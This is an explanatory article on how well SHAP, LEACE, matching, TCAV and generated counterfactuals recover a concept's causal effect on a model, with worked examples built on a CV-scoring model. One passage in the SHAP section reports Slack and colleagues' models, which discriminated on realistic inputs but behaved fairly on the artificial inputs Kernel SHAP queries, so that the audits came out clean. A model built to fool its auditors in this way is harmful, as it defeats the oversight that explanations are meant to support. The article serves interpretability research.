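# How well SHAP, LEACE, matching and generated counterfactuals recover a concept's causal effect on a model

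## What it means to recover a concept's causal effect

Concept-based explanation, a branch of machine-learning interpretability, describes a model's behaviour in terms of concepts, which are human-readable properties of an input such as an applicant's gender, the service in a restaurant review or a patient's headache. A concept-based method (an explainer) takes a trained model (the explained model) and scores how much a concept affects its output. For example, someone auditing a hiring model may want to know whether gender affects the output more than experience does.

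Explainers compute widely different quantities, so their scores are hard to interpret without first deciding what they should equal. Work that began around 2019 uses the concept's causal effect as the standard. This is the change in the model's output that would follow if the concept changed and only the things it influences changed with it.

### A model that scores CVs

Suppose a model takes in personal statements from job applicants and outputs a score. The applicants come from a world in which some facts about a person influence others. A structural causal model (SCM) writes such a world down as equations, one per variable, each giving the variable's value from its causes and a noise term that stands for everything the equation leaves out. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, wrote an SCM of this kind for job applications. Gender, race and age group have no causes in it.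 Education has all three as causes, on a scale from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate):

$$\text{education} = \text{round}\big(0.4 \times (\text{race} + \text{age} + \text{gender}) + \varepsilon\big)$$

Here ε is the noise term, small integers represent the demographic categories, and results beyond either end of the scale are set to that end. Education then influences work experience, certificates, volunteering and the applicant's quality. Gender directly influences only education, so any effect it has on quality runs through education. The coefficients are invented, loosely inspired by US labour statistics.

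An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, do(gender = 1) replaces gender's own equation with the constant 1 (male) and leaves every other equation unchanged. If a woman's race and age codes add up to 3 and her noise term is 0.1, her education is 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 = 1.3, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. Under do(gender = 1), with the same noise, it is 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 = 1.7, which rounds to 2, a master's. For another woman with the same codes but a noise term of 0.4, the sums are 1.6 and 2.0, so she has a master's degree either way.

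Suppose the scoring model gives every applicant 40 points, plus 10 for each level of education, plus 3 if the text presents the applicant as a man. The woman with the bachelor's degree scores 50. The statement she would have written as a man scores 40 + 20 + 3 = 63, so the total effect of gender on her score is 13. Education is a mediator, a variable that the concept influences and that carries part of its effect. The total effect includes the change in education. If education stays at a bachelor's degree while gender changes, the score rises from 50 to 53, so the direct effect is 3. For the woman with the master's degree, both effects are 3.

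The right number depends on the question. An auditor checking whether the model reacts to gender itself needs the direct effect, 3. An applicant who asks whether she would have scored higher as a man, with the schooling she would then have had, needs the total effect, 13. An explainer that recovers one of these exactly will look wrong when scored against the other. LIBERTy's reference effects, which the benchmark computes from its own counterfactual pairs and treats as correct, are total effects, so an explainer that recovers direct effects can score badly on it.

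A confounder is a variable that influences both the concept under study and the rest of the text or the outcome. Gender has no confounders in this SCM because nothing causes it, so comparing men's average score with women's would give the right total effect. The same kind of comparison fails for education, because age group raises education and also directly raises work experience. Before rounding, experience rises by 0.5 for each step in age group and by 0.3 for each step in education. Applicants with a master's degree are therefore older on average, and some of their extra experience comes from age rather than education. If the model rewards experience, comparing average scores by degree wrongly counts the effect of that age-related experience as an effect of education.

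### CaCE and ICaCE

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned this into a target for explainers. For a model *f*, inputs *X* and a concept *C* that is either present (1) or absent (0), the causal concept effect is

$$\text{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=0)]$$

where 𝔼 is the average over the population. Without the two do-operators, the formula gives the plain difference in average output between inputs that have the concept and inputs that lack it. Goyal and colleagues call that quantity ConExp, for conditional expectation, and use it as a baseline.

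"Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)" uses pictures of coloured bars to show that an explainer's score for a concept can differ greatly from the concept's causal effect. The network classifies bars as horizontal or vertical, and the concept is the bar's colour. The experimenters could repaint any bar without changing the rest of the picture, so they could compute the CaCE exactly. In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The trained network still gave the same prediction when a bar changed colour, so the CaCE of colour was zero. But the explainer TCAV, which measures how sensitive the output is to a learned direction for the concept inside the network, gave colour the maximum score of 1.0.

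Their other bar datasets can be used to check ConExp. When 60% of horizontal bars and 40% of vertical bars were red, the CaCE was 0.00 but ConExp was 0.21. Correlation alone accounts for this, because if the classes are equally large, a perfect classifier whose output does not depend on colour must have a ConExp of 0.2. When the proportions were 99% and 1%, the network did come to rely on colour, and the CaCE rose to 0.58 and ConExp to 1.00. But a perfect classifier that did not rely on colour would have had a ConExp of 0.98 on the same data. So when a concept is strongly correlated with the class, ConExp hardly distinguishes a model that uses the concept from one that does not.

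Averages have a weakness of their own. Over the two women in the CV example the CaCE of gender is 8, which is nobody's effect. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, took the most practical question to be why a model produced its output for an actual input, and scored explainers on the individual causal concept effect. For an input *x* that arose from circumstances *u*, when concept *C* goes from *c* to *c′*, it is

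$$\text{ICaCE}_f(x, c \to c') = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=c',\, U=u)] - f(x)$$

The circumstances *u* are everything about the case that the intervention must leave unchanged, including the noise term of 0.1 in the CV example. The ICaCE is an expectation because the same circumstances could produce more than one wording. Where only one text can result, the ICaCE is the model's output on the counterfactual text (the text as it would have been had the concept taken another value) minus its output on the original. A classifier outputs one probability per class, so its CaCE and ICaCE are vectors with one entry per class.

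### The model's reaction and the world's

Both definitions measure a concept's effect on the explained model's output. The concept can have a quite different effect on the quantity the model tries to predict, which has its own causes. CEBaB (Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark) contains restaurant reviews that people edited to change one aspect of the meal, with star ratings from human readers before and after the edit. To compare the two effects, Abraham and colleagues measured the average change in those ratings and the change in the ratings predicted by BERT, a small language model they had trained on the task.

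| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Change in readers' star rating | Change in BERT's predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues call the two sets of figures well aligned, and they are for food and noise. For service, however, BERT's prediction moves by 0.44 stars more than the readers' ratings do. An explainer that returned 0.98, the change in the readers' ratings, would therefore understate the effect on BERT.

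A concept can also affect a model's predictions less than it affects the outcome being predicted. Toker and colleagues measure both effects in LIBERTy's CV data by adding up the absolute changes in the class probabilities when a concept changes. Age group has an effect of 0.913 on an applicant's quality in the SCM, but only 0.355 on the predictions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. For gender, the effects are 0.369 and 0.208. GPT-4o was not trained on the SCM's labels, so there was little reason to expect it to match them.

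This is also why an invented SCM can serve as a standard. As Toker and colleagues argue, an explanation is faithful or unfaithful to the model it explains, and that model reacts in a definite way to changes in a text whether or not the world behind the text is realistic. I think this settles what the correct answer is for such texts, but the explainer that does best on them may not do best on real CVs.

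Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, also emphasize that a model can encode a concept without using it. Suppose the CV model's internal vector has one coordinate for education and one for gender, and the output layer multiplies education by 10 and gender by 0. A probe (a small classifier that predicts a concept from internal vectors) would recover gender without error, yet gender has no direct effect on the score. It still has a total effect, because gender affects education. Even without the gender coordinate, a probe could predict gender better than chance, because men in this SCM have more education on average.

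### Two measures of success

Write *y* for the reference effect and *ŷ* for the explainer's estimate. Abraham and colleagues compare them by three distances:

- Cosine distance, $1 - \frac{y \cdot \hat{y}}{\|y\|\,\|\hat{y}\|}$, depends only on direction, that is, on which classes gain probability and which lose it. It runs from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite).
- L2 distance, $\|y - \hat{y}\|$, is the ordinary straight-line distance and depends on both direction and size.
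- Norm difference, $\big|\,\|y\| - \|\hat{y}\|\,\big|$, depends only on size.

Toker and colleagues take the mean of the three as their error distance. Zero is perfect and lower is better.

Many explainers return scores on their own scale, so measuring the distance between those scores and the true effects penalises them for the scale. Gat and colleagues proposed a weaker requirement, order-faithfulness, under which an explainer should score one concept change above another exactly when its true effect is larger. Toker and colleagues turned this requirement into a measure. For one input and two concept changes, they subtract one reference effect from the other, do the same with the explainer's two estimates, and compute the share of entries in which the two differences have the same sign. The order-faithfulness score is the average of this share over inputs and pairs of changes, and higher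 is better.

An explainer can rank effects correctly while getting their sizes wrong. Suppose a model has two classes, reject and accept, and each effect is written as (change in reject, change in accept). The reference effect is (−0.3, +0.3) for more education and (−0.1, +0.1) for a change of gender. An explainer that multiplies every effect by five estimates these as (−1.5, +1.5) and (−0.5, +0.5). For education, the cosine distance is 0 and the L2 distance and norm difference are both 1.70, so the error distance, which is the mean of the three, is 1.13. An explainer that always returned zero would have an L2 distance and norm difference a quarter as large. Order-faithfulness is still 1, because the reference effects differ by (−0.2, +0.2) and the estimates by (−1.0, +1.0), which have the same signs.

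An explainer can also have small errors and still rank the concepts wrongly. If the true changes in acceptance are 0.12 and 0.10 and the explainer returns 0.10 and 0.12, each estimate is off by only 0.02, but the order is reversed.

Order-faithfulness can also miss effects with the wrong sign. Adding (+0.4, −0.4) to both reference effects gives estimates of (+0.1, −0.1) for education and (+0.3, −0.3) for gender. The difference between the two effects is unchanged, so the score is still 1, even though by these estimates more education lowers the chance of acceptance. Cosine distance detects the error, since it is at its maximum of 2 for both concepts.

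Toker and colleagues do not state a chance level for order-faithfulness. An explainer that orders two changes by coin flip agrees with the true order half the time, so chance is 0.5 if there are no ties. Ties can lower the score, because when an explainer returns the same estimate for both changes, the difference is zero, which matches neither a positive nor a negative sign. An explainer may therefore score well below 0.5 because it often returns ties, rather than because it ranks concepts backwards.

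Toker and colleagues also use a version for whole populations, which ranks the concepts by the absolute size of their CaCE. Seven concepts give only 21 pairs to compare, so a random ordering has a mean score of 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.16. A single score of 0.6 is less than one standard deviation above that mean, which makes it weak evidence that a method ranks concepts better than chance.

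### The missing text

All of this requires a reference effect, which ordinary data do not contain. Anyone with access to the explained model can run it on any text, but the counterfactual text is missing. An archive of applications contains the statement a woman wrote, not the one she would have written as a man. It may also contain statements by men, but those men differ from her in other ways too. Gat and colleagues point out that producing the true counterfactual requires the complete data-generating process, meaning every equation as well as the causal graph, and nobody has that for real texts.

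A benchmark must therefore make its own pairs of original and counterfactual texts. In CEBaB, people edited reviews to create the counterfactuals. LIBERTy generates them by rerunning a structural causal model (SCM) with the same noise after changing one concept. Human edits only approximate the true counterfactual, which nobody knows. LIBERTy's pairs are exact relative to its own SCM, but its texts are synthetic.

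In ordinary use, an explainer has no such pairs, so each of the four families substitutes something else for the missing text. Attribution methods use inputs with some features (SHAP) or concepts (ConceptSHAP) missing, and divide the model's output or accuracy among them according to what each adds. Linear concept erasure, represented here mainly by LEACE, keeps the original text but edits the model's internal vectors for it so that no linear classifier can predict the concept from them. Matching uses a real text by someone else that already has the target value and otherwise resembles the original. Counterfactual generation uses a language model to rewrite the original so that the concept takes the target value.

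## SHAP on input features: what a Shapley value measures

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the best-known attribution method. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed it to explain single predictions. SHAP takes the difference between the model's prediction for one input and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the input features. It does this with a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a group's payoff among its players.

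Users often read the shares as effects. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results. That reading is safe for some models but not others, and small examples show why.

### How SHAP divides a prediction

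A Shapley value requires a value function *v*, which assigns a number to every set of features (a coalition). In SHAP, *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output when only the features in *S* are known. With no features known, this is the average prediction. With all of them known, it is the actual prediction *f*(*x*). The calculation has three steps:

1. Put the features in some order and start from the average prediction.
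2. Reveal the features one at a time, and credit each with the change in *v* when it joins.
3. Do the same for every possible order, and average each feature's credits.

For feature *i* out of a set *N* of *n* features, this gives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of all *n*! orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

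Suppose the CV model from the previous section (40 points, plus 10 per level of education, plus 3 for a man) takes education and gender directly as inputs instead of a text. If half the applicants are men and the average education level is 1.5, the average score is 56.5. The woman with a bachelor's degree (level 1) scores 50, so SHAP divides a difference of −6.5 points between the two inputs. If an unknown input varies as it does among all applicants, education receives 10 × (1 − 1.5) = −5 and gender 3 × (0 − 0.5) = −1.5, whichever input becomes known first.

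Her SHAP value for gender is −1.5, but the direct effect of gender on her score is 3 points. SHAP compares her with the average applicant, whereas a causal effect compares her with herself as a man. A man with the same degree would have a SHAP value of +1.5 for gender, which differs from hers by 3. In a linear model, subtracting one SHAP value from the other therefore recovers the direct effect. But the total effect of gender on her score is 13 points, and neither gender value includes the 10 points that come through education.

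Lundberg and Lee justified the Shapley rule by three properties. Local accuracy requires the shares and the average prediction to add up to the actual prediction. Missingness requires absent features to receive no credit. Consistency requires that a feature's share not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every coalition. They claimed that only Shapley values have all three properties. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample. A method that always reveals the features in one fixed order also has all three properties, yet it gives different shares. Uniqueness requires a further condition, symmetry, under which interchangeable features receive equal credit. Even with symmetry, the theorem determines only how to divide the credit for a chosen *v*.

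With n features there are 2ⁿ coalitions, so exact calculation becomes impractical as n grows. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP samples coalitions and estimates all the Shapley values together with a weighted linear regression.

### What it means for a feature to be unknown

Most models need a value for every input, so SHAP must fill in the unknown ones. Two value functions do this differently:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] \qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

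The conditional version of a Shapley value draws the unknown features from cases that share the known values. The marginal, or interventional, version draws them from the whole population, regardless of the known values. If all that is known about an applicant is that she is a woman, the conditional version draws her education from other women, and the marginal version draws it from the whole population. The two versions agree when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional expectation but assumed independence to make it computable, so Kernel SHAP estimates the marginal expectation.

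Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the marginal approximation was right and that the conditional definition was wrong. In their main example, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are always equal, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model is *f* = *x*₁. For the input (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the average is ½, so the two features share a difference of ½. In the conditional version, knowing either feature reveals the other, so *v* is 1 for every coalition except the empty one. Whichever feature comes first in the order therefore receives the full ½, and averaging over both orders gives each feature ¼. This assigns half the credit to *x*₂, which the model does not use. In the marginal version, knowing *x*₂ leaves *v* at ½, so *x*₂ receives 0 and *x*₁ receives ½.

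Their argument distinguishes a fact about a person from the value entered into the model. An experimenter can enter "male" for a female applicant without changing her schooling. Intervening on the inputs in this way leaves the other inputs with their usual distribution, so the marginal expectation gives the model's average output under the intervention.

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two versions on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor measurements, and found the marginal version more accurate. This is weak support because they defined a feature's correct share as its coefficient times its distance from the mean. That is the formula for marginal SHAP on a linear model, so the definition largely determined the result.

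Sundararajan and Najmi observed the same failure of conditional SHAP on real data. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten measurements on 442 patients. The model used only three of the measurements, but conditional SHAP also gave credit to the other seven. They also found that conditional SHAP fails when data are sparse. If an input shares no feature values with any other training example, any one of its features is enough to identify it. The first feature added then gets all the credit, and averaging over the possible orderings gives every feature an equal share, whatever the model computes.

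Crediting unused features can be useful. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) mentions redlining, in which lenders use a neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. An auditor may want race to receive credit there even though the model does not use it directly. Conditional SHAP can provide that, but its shares then depend on which features the auditor lists. Suppose *f* is 1 when *A* and *B* are both 1, and 0 otherwise, and the two features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. For the input (1, 1), each receives 0.375. If we add a feature *C* that always equals *B*, Kumar and colleagues' formulas give 0.417 to *A* and 0.167 each to *B* and *C*, or 0.333 together. *B* now appears less than half as important as *A*, although the model's predictions are the same.

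The marginal version avoids that problem but evaluates the model on combinations that never occur. If a third feature is always the product of the first two, varying it separately produces inputs unlike any in the training data, and the model's outputs on those inputs affect the explanation. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues exploited this. Slack's models discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial combinations that Kernel SHAP uses, so the explanations made the models look fair.

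### When one input causes another

Janzing and colleagues' argument concerns what the model does with its inputs, not how the inputs affect each other in the world. Suppose *x*₁ causes *x*₂, so that *x*₂ always takes the value of *x*₁, and the model is *f* = *x*₂. For example, *x*₁ could be gender and *x*₂ a degree, in an extreme world where gender alone decides who gets one. Changing *x*₁ from 0 to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1, so the total effect of *x*₁ is 1, but its direct effect is 0 because the model uses only *x*₂.

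SHAP measures contributions relative to the average output of ½, and on that scale the total effect of *x*₁ is ½. The marginal version assigns 0 to *x*₁ and ½ to *x*₂. The conditional version assigns ¼ to each, which is half the total effect of *x*₁.

The conditional version does not reliably approximate total effects, because it uses only the model's outputs and the joint distribution of the features, neither of which shows which feature is the cause. If *x*₂ caused *x*₁ instead, the data could be exactly the same. The total effect of *x*₁ would then be 0, but its conditional share would still be ¼.

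Local accuracy creates a further difficulty because it requires the shares to add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, which is only ½ in the original example. There *x*₂ also has a total effect of 1, or ½ on SHAP's scale, so the two total effects add up to 1 on that scale. No method that satisfies local accuracy can give the correct total effect for both the cause and its mediator here, even with better estimation, because the effect that passes through the mediator counts toward both totals.

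### When either input is enough

Shapley values can misstate a feature's effect even without dependence between features. Let *f* = *x*₁ OR *x*₂, which is 1 if at least one of the features is 1. Sundararajan and Najmi's Baseline Shapley replaces unknown features with their values in a fixed baseline input, so it requires no distribution. With the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), setting the first feature to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1, and setting the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature ½. But changing either feature alone from 1 to 0 leaves the output at 1, so each has an individual effect of 0.

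Replacing OR with AND produces the same shares. The first feature to join adds nothing and the second raises the output to 1, so each again averages ½. But changing either feature alone now lowers the output from 1 to 0. The shares alone therefore don't show whether changing one feature would change the output.

Kumar and colleagues discuss an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton that combines the two patterns. A beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations at that temperature, and a baseline with neither mutation at another temperature, Baseline Shapley gives ⅔ to temperature and ⅙ to each mutation. Changing only the temperature to its baseline value would prevent long wings, but removing only one mutation would not. The Shapley values rank temperature above the mutations, as the individual effects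 do, but they give each mutation a positive score even though its individual effect is zero.

Leave-one-out scores, a common alternative for text, directly measure how much the output changes when one word is removed. They would be (0, 0) for OR and (1, 1) for AND. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) proved that, apart from a degenerate case, leave-one-out scores cannot be Shapley values. Their drawback is that they need not sum to the difference between the output and the baseline's output. That difference is 1 in both examples, but the scores sum to 0 for OR and 2 for AND.

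### Results for whole classes of models

Bilodeau and colleagues asked how much a user can infer from an attribution when the model might be any member of a large class. The user knows one feature's score for one input and wants to decide between two hypotheses about the output near that input, for instance that it rises or falls as the feature increases. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the first hypothesis, that the user keeps it. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the second, that the user rejects the first. Tossing a coin gives a sum of 1 for the two, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no way of using the attribution can give a higher sum.

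This theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is another name for local accuracy. Linearity here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Marginal SHAP has both properties. Conditional SHAP gave credit to the unused copy of *x*₁, so it is not linear in this sense when features are correlated, and the theorem does not cover it.

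A model with a single input illustrates the proof. Suppose it scores applicants by years of experience, and near five years the score rises by one point per year. By completeness, the SHAP value for an applicant with five years equals her score minus the average score. If the model gives people with twenty years very high scores, the average is above hers and the value is negative; if it gives them very low scores, the value is positive, even though the slope at five years hasn't changed. Adjusting the distant scores can therefore give a model that rises at five years and a model that falls at five years the same SHAP value, so the value can't be used to tell them apart.

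This requires two assumptions. First, the class must contain models that follow any behaviour of interest near the input and simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere, which neural networks of reasonable size can do. Second, the feature must have room to vary, and the baseline data must include values outside the neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the result for continuous features and expect it to extend to discrete features with more than a few values, so it does not cover gender coded as 0 or 1. For a binary feature in a model without interactions, the marginal SHAP value at 1 is (1 − *p*) times the direct effect, where *p* is the proportion of ones, so its sign is correct and dividing by 1 − *p* gives the correct size. This no longer holds when features interact, as in the OR model.

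The theorem is about the worst case, so trained networks might still behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested SHAP against measured effects. For each of eight datasets of tables or images, they trained ten neural networks, picked 20 test examples, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range while holding the others fixed. They used the model's outputs to determine whether increasing the feature raised the prediction, and whether the prediction was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP was close to random guessing on both questions. Simple local methods such as the gradient could do better on tables, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. These tests measure small direct effects, so they provide little evidence about a change as large as from one gender to another, and none about total effects.

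*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) uses a logical standard instead. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their current values guarantees it. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient, and a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. In the paper's example, a model has four binary features and outputs 1 when *x*₁ is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. For the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the output is 0. The only minimal sufficient set is {*x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄}, since fixing all three at 0 guarantees that output whatever *x*₁ is, and leaving any of them free does not. *x*₁ is therefore irrelevant, yet it has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms, 0.172, compared with −0.120 for each of the others.

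The individual effects agree with the logic. Changing *x*₁ alone leaves the output at 0, and changing any of the others alone turns it to 1. Shapley values give the top rank to the only feature that has no effect when changed alone. Marques-Silva and Huang assume independent features with equally likely values, so the conditional and marginal versions coincide and the dispute over which to use does not affect this result.

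They checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features and found that in 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one input. This overstates how often a given explanation goes wrong, because each function has 16 inputs and one failure is enough to count it. Across all 1,048,544 inputs, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in 105,184 cases, or about 10%, and ranks first in 0.16%. These frequencies also weight every possible function equally, and trained models may be quite unlike a typical one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions of any number of variables, so the problem is not due to the functions being small. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds the opposite error, in which a relevant feature has a Shapley value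 of exactly zero.

Marques-Silva and Huang's example shows that the Shapley value of *x*₁ should not be read as the effect of changing *x*₁ for this input. It does not support their broader conclusion that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. The average output is 3/16 over all inputs and 3/8 over inputs with *x*₁ = 0, so *x*₁ does contribute to the difference between this prediction and the average.

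### Adding causal knowledge

One response is to give SHAP the causal information it lacks. Kumar and colleagues describe asymmetric Shapley values, a proposal by Frye and colleagues that drops the symmetry condition. Instead of averaging over every order, it can use only the orders in which causes come before their effects. An alternative is to keep all the orders and change the value function to

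$$v_{\text{do}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

where the intervention takes place in the world, so that other features respond to it. Janzing and colleagues' intervention changed only the numbers entered into the model. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) cites two proposals in this general direction, the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues and a method by Jung and colleagues for measuring causal contributions through do-interventions.

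The table below shows what each change achieves in the two-feature examples. Here *x*₁ causes *x*₂, and both equal 1. Each cell gives the share of *x*₁ and then the share of *x*₂. The asymmetric row uses the conditional value function.

| Quantity | Model uses the cause, *f* = *x*₁ | Model uses the effect, *f* = *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect, measured from the average | ½, 0 | ½, ½ |
| Marginal SHAP | ½, 0 | 0, ½ |
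| Conditional SHAP | ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼ |
| Asymmetric, causes first | ½, 0 | ½, 0 |
| Do-operator in *v*, all orders | ½, 0 | ¼, ¼ |

Putting the do-operator in the value function removes the undeserved credit for *x*₂ when the model uses only *x*₁, because setting *x*₂ does not alter its cause, *x*₁. When the model uses only *x*₂, the method still splits the credit between *x*₁ and the mediator *x*₂. Placing causes first gives *x*₁ its full total effect in both models, but gives *x*₂ nothing in the second, even though *x*₂ is the only feature that model uses. Local accuracy prevents all four methods from matching the total effects of both features in the last column.

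Both repairs also depend on knowing the causal structure. Asymmetric values can work with partial knowledge, but Kumar and colleagues consider it a serious limitation that these values are sensitive to how much the user knows. The debate is still open, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues for including causal context when measuring feature importance.

### Credit instead of intervention

One can also defend Shapley values while accepting that they are not effects. Sundararajan and Najmi describe attribution as dividing up the blame for the whole difference between a prediction and its baseline, and they trace the mathematics to the problem of sharing a joint cost. On this view, the equal split for OR is reasonable. If either of two references would have been enough to get someone a job, it would be strange to say that neither helped, even though removing one would have changed nothing. The whole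 difference has to be divided somehow, and Shapley's rule gives equal shares to features that play the same part.

Kumar and colleagues describe the question SHAP answers as why the model returned *f*(*x*) rather than its average output. They doubt that people often want to know this, since there may be no case whose output is the average, and they show how the answer can mislead someone who plans to act on it. Let *f*(*x*) = 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* has mean 0 and variance 1, so the average output is 0. A person at *x* = 1 has an output of 2 and a SHAP value of 2, which can seem like a reason to increase *x* further. But 2 is the maximum output, so any change to *x* would lower it.

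The defence of SHAP as a way to assign credit is sound, but an audit needs to measure effects. If SHAP values are shares of a difference, a feature with a value of zero may still have an effect, and the feature with the larger of two values may not have the larger effect. Credit matches effect in size if the baseline differs from the input in only one feature. That feature receives *f*(*x*) − *f*(baseline), which is the direct effect with its sign reversed. But the user can calculate this by running the model on both inputs, without Shapley's formula. For questions about a model's response, Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend changing the feature and querying the model repeatedly.

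### Words are not concepts

On text, that advice runs into the problem of the missing counterfactual, because SHAP usually scores words or word fragments there, not concepts such as an applicant's gender. Several phrases in a personal statement may indicate gender, and one can substitute for another. Suppose the CV model adds its 3 points for a man if it finds either "men's rowing team" or "boys' school", and a statement contains both. With blanks as the baseline, each phrase receives 1.5 points, although deleting only one would not change the model's score.

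Here the two values add up to 3, the direct effect of gender, but summing the values of all gendered phrases recovers this effect only if the phrases do not interact with the rest of the text. Suppose the model adds the 3 points only when the statement also mentions a degree. The structure is then the same as in the beetle example, and the degree receives 2 points and each gendered phrase 0.5. The phrases now sum to 1, although deleting both would lower the applicant's score by 3 points. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a related theoretical result, that standard attribution fails even for very simple functions when they contain a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

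Deleting words also produces a different text from the one an audit needs. Without "men's" and "boys'", a statement indicates no gender, whereas the counterfactual describes a woman with whatever education and experience she would have had. Causal variants of SHAP do not solve this problem, because the relevant causal relations are between gender, education and experience, not between the words that express them. CEBaB and LIBERTy do not score SHAP on input features. When such comparisons include Shapley values, they use ConceptSHAP, which divides credit among concepts instead of words.

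## Shapley values and sensitivity scores for concepts

SHAP can only assign an effect to words that are in the text, and some concepts aren't mentioned there. CEBaB gives the example of a four-star review, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter". Adding that the restaurant was noisy lowers the rating to three. A model that agreed with these ratings would also predict one star less, but SHAP couldn't assign that effect to any word in the original review because none of them is about noise.

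Other concepts are spread over a whole text. Toker and colleagues show a marketing applicant's statement before and after an intervention that raises her socioeconomic status from low to medium and leaves the other listed concepts unchanged. The sentence about her background changes, but the new version also says that she has taken opportunities to lead teams. A list of words for socioeconomic status would not include that phrase, though a hiring model may well react to it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same point about pictures, where a concept such as "woman" can be implicit in the whole image rather than in any group of pixels.

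TCAV and ConceptSHAP therefore look for concepts in the model's activations, the internal vectors it computes from an input.

### TCAV: the slope along a concept direction

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) for image classifiers. To find out whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", an analyst does the following:

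1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and record the network's activations for both at one layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The vector *v* perpendicular to its boundary, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector.
3. For each picture of a zebra, calculate how fast the zebra output rises as the activations move along *v*.

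If *a*(*x*) is the activation vector for input *x* and *h* is the rest of the network, up to the raw class output before its conversion into a probability, this slope is

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(a(x) + \epsilon v) - h(a(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures with a positive slope. Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

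Suppose the CV model has a layer with one coordinate for education and one for gender. The slope is 10 along the education coordinate and 3 along the gender coordinate, which are the direct effects. Both concepts get a TCAV score of 1.0, because the score depends only on how often the slope is positive, not on its size, and both slopes are positive for every applicant. A slope can be positive for every input and still be negligible, which may be why colour got the maximum score in Goyal and colleagues' experiment with coloured bars, where its causal effect was zero.

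Kim and colleagues had better results in their own test. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. To see which cue a network relied on, they measured its accuracy on pictures without captions. The networks relied mainly on the image for cabs, while for cucumbers the cue they used depended on how reliable the captions had been in training. TCAV scores followed the same pattern. When 50 people judged from saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, they picked the more important cue only 52% of the time, which is about chance. Removing captions is a real intervention, so this is evidence that TCAV can identify which of two cues matters more, but it does not test whether the score gives the size of an effect.

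Using the slope itself instead of its sign would restore some information about the effect's size, but a slope describes only a very small change. If the CV model gave 10 × max(0, education − 1) points for education, the slope for an applicant with only high school (level 0) would be 0, although a doctorate (level 3) would earn her 20 points. For an applicant with a master's (level 2), the slope would be 10. Extrapolating from that slope, she would lose 20 points if she had stopped after high school, but the actual loss would be 10.

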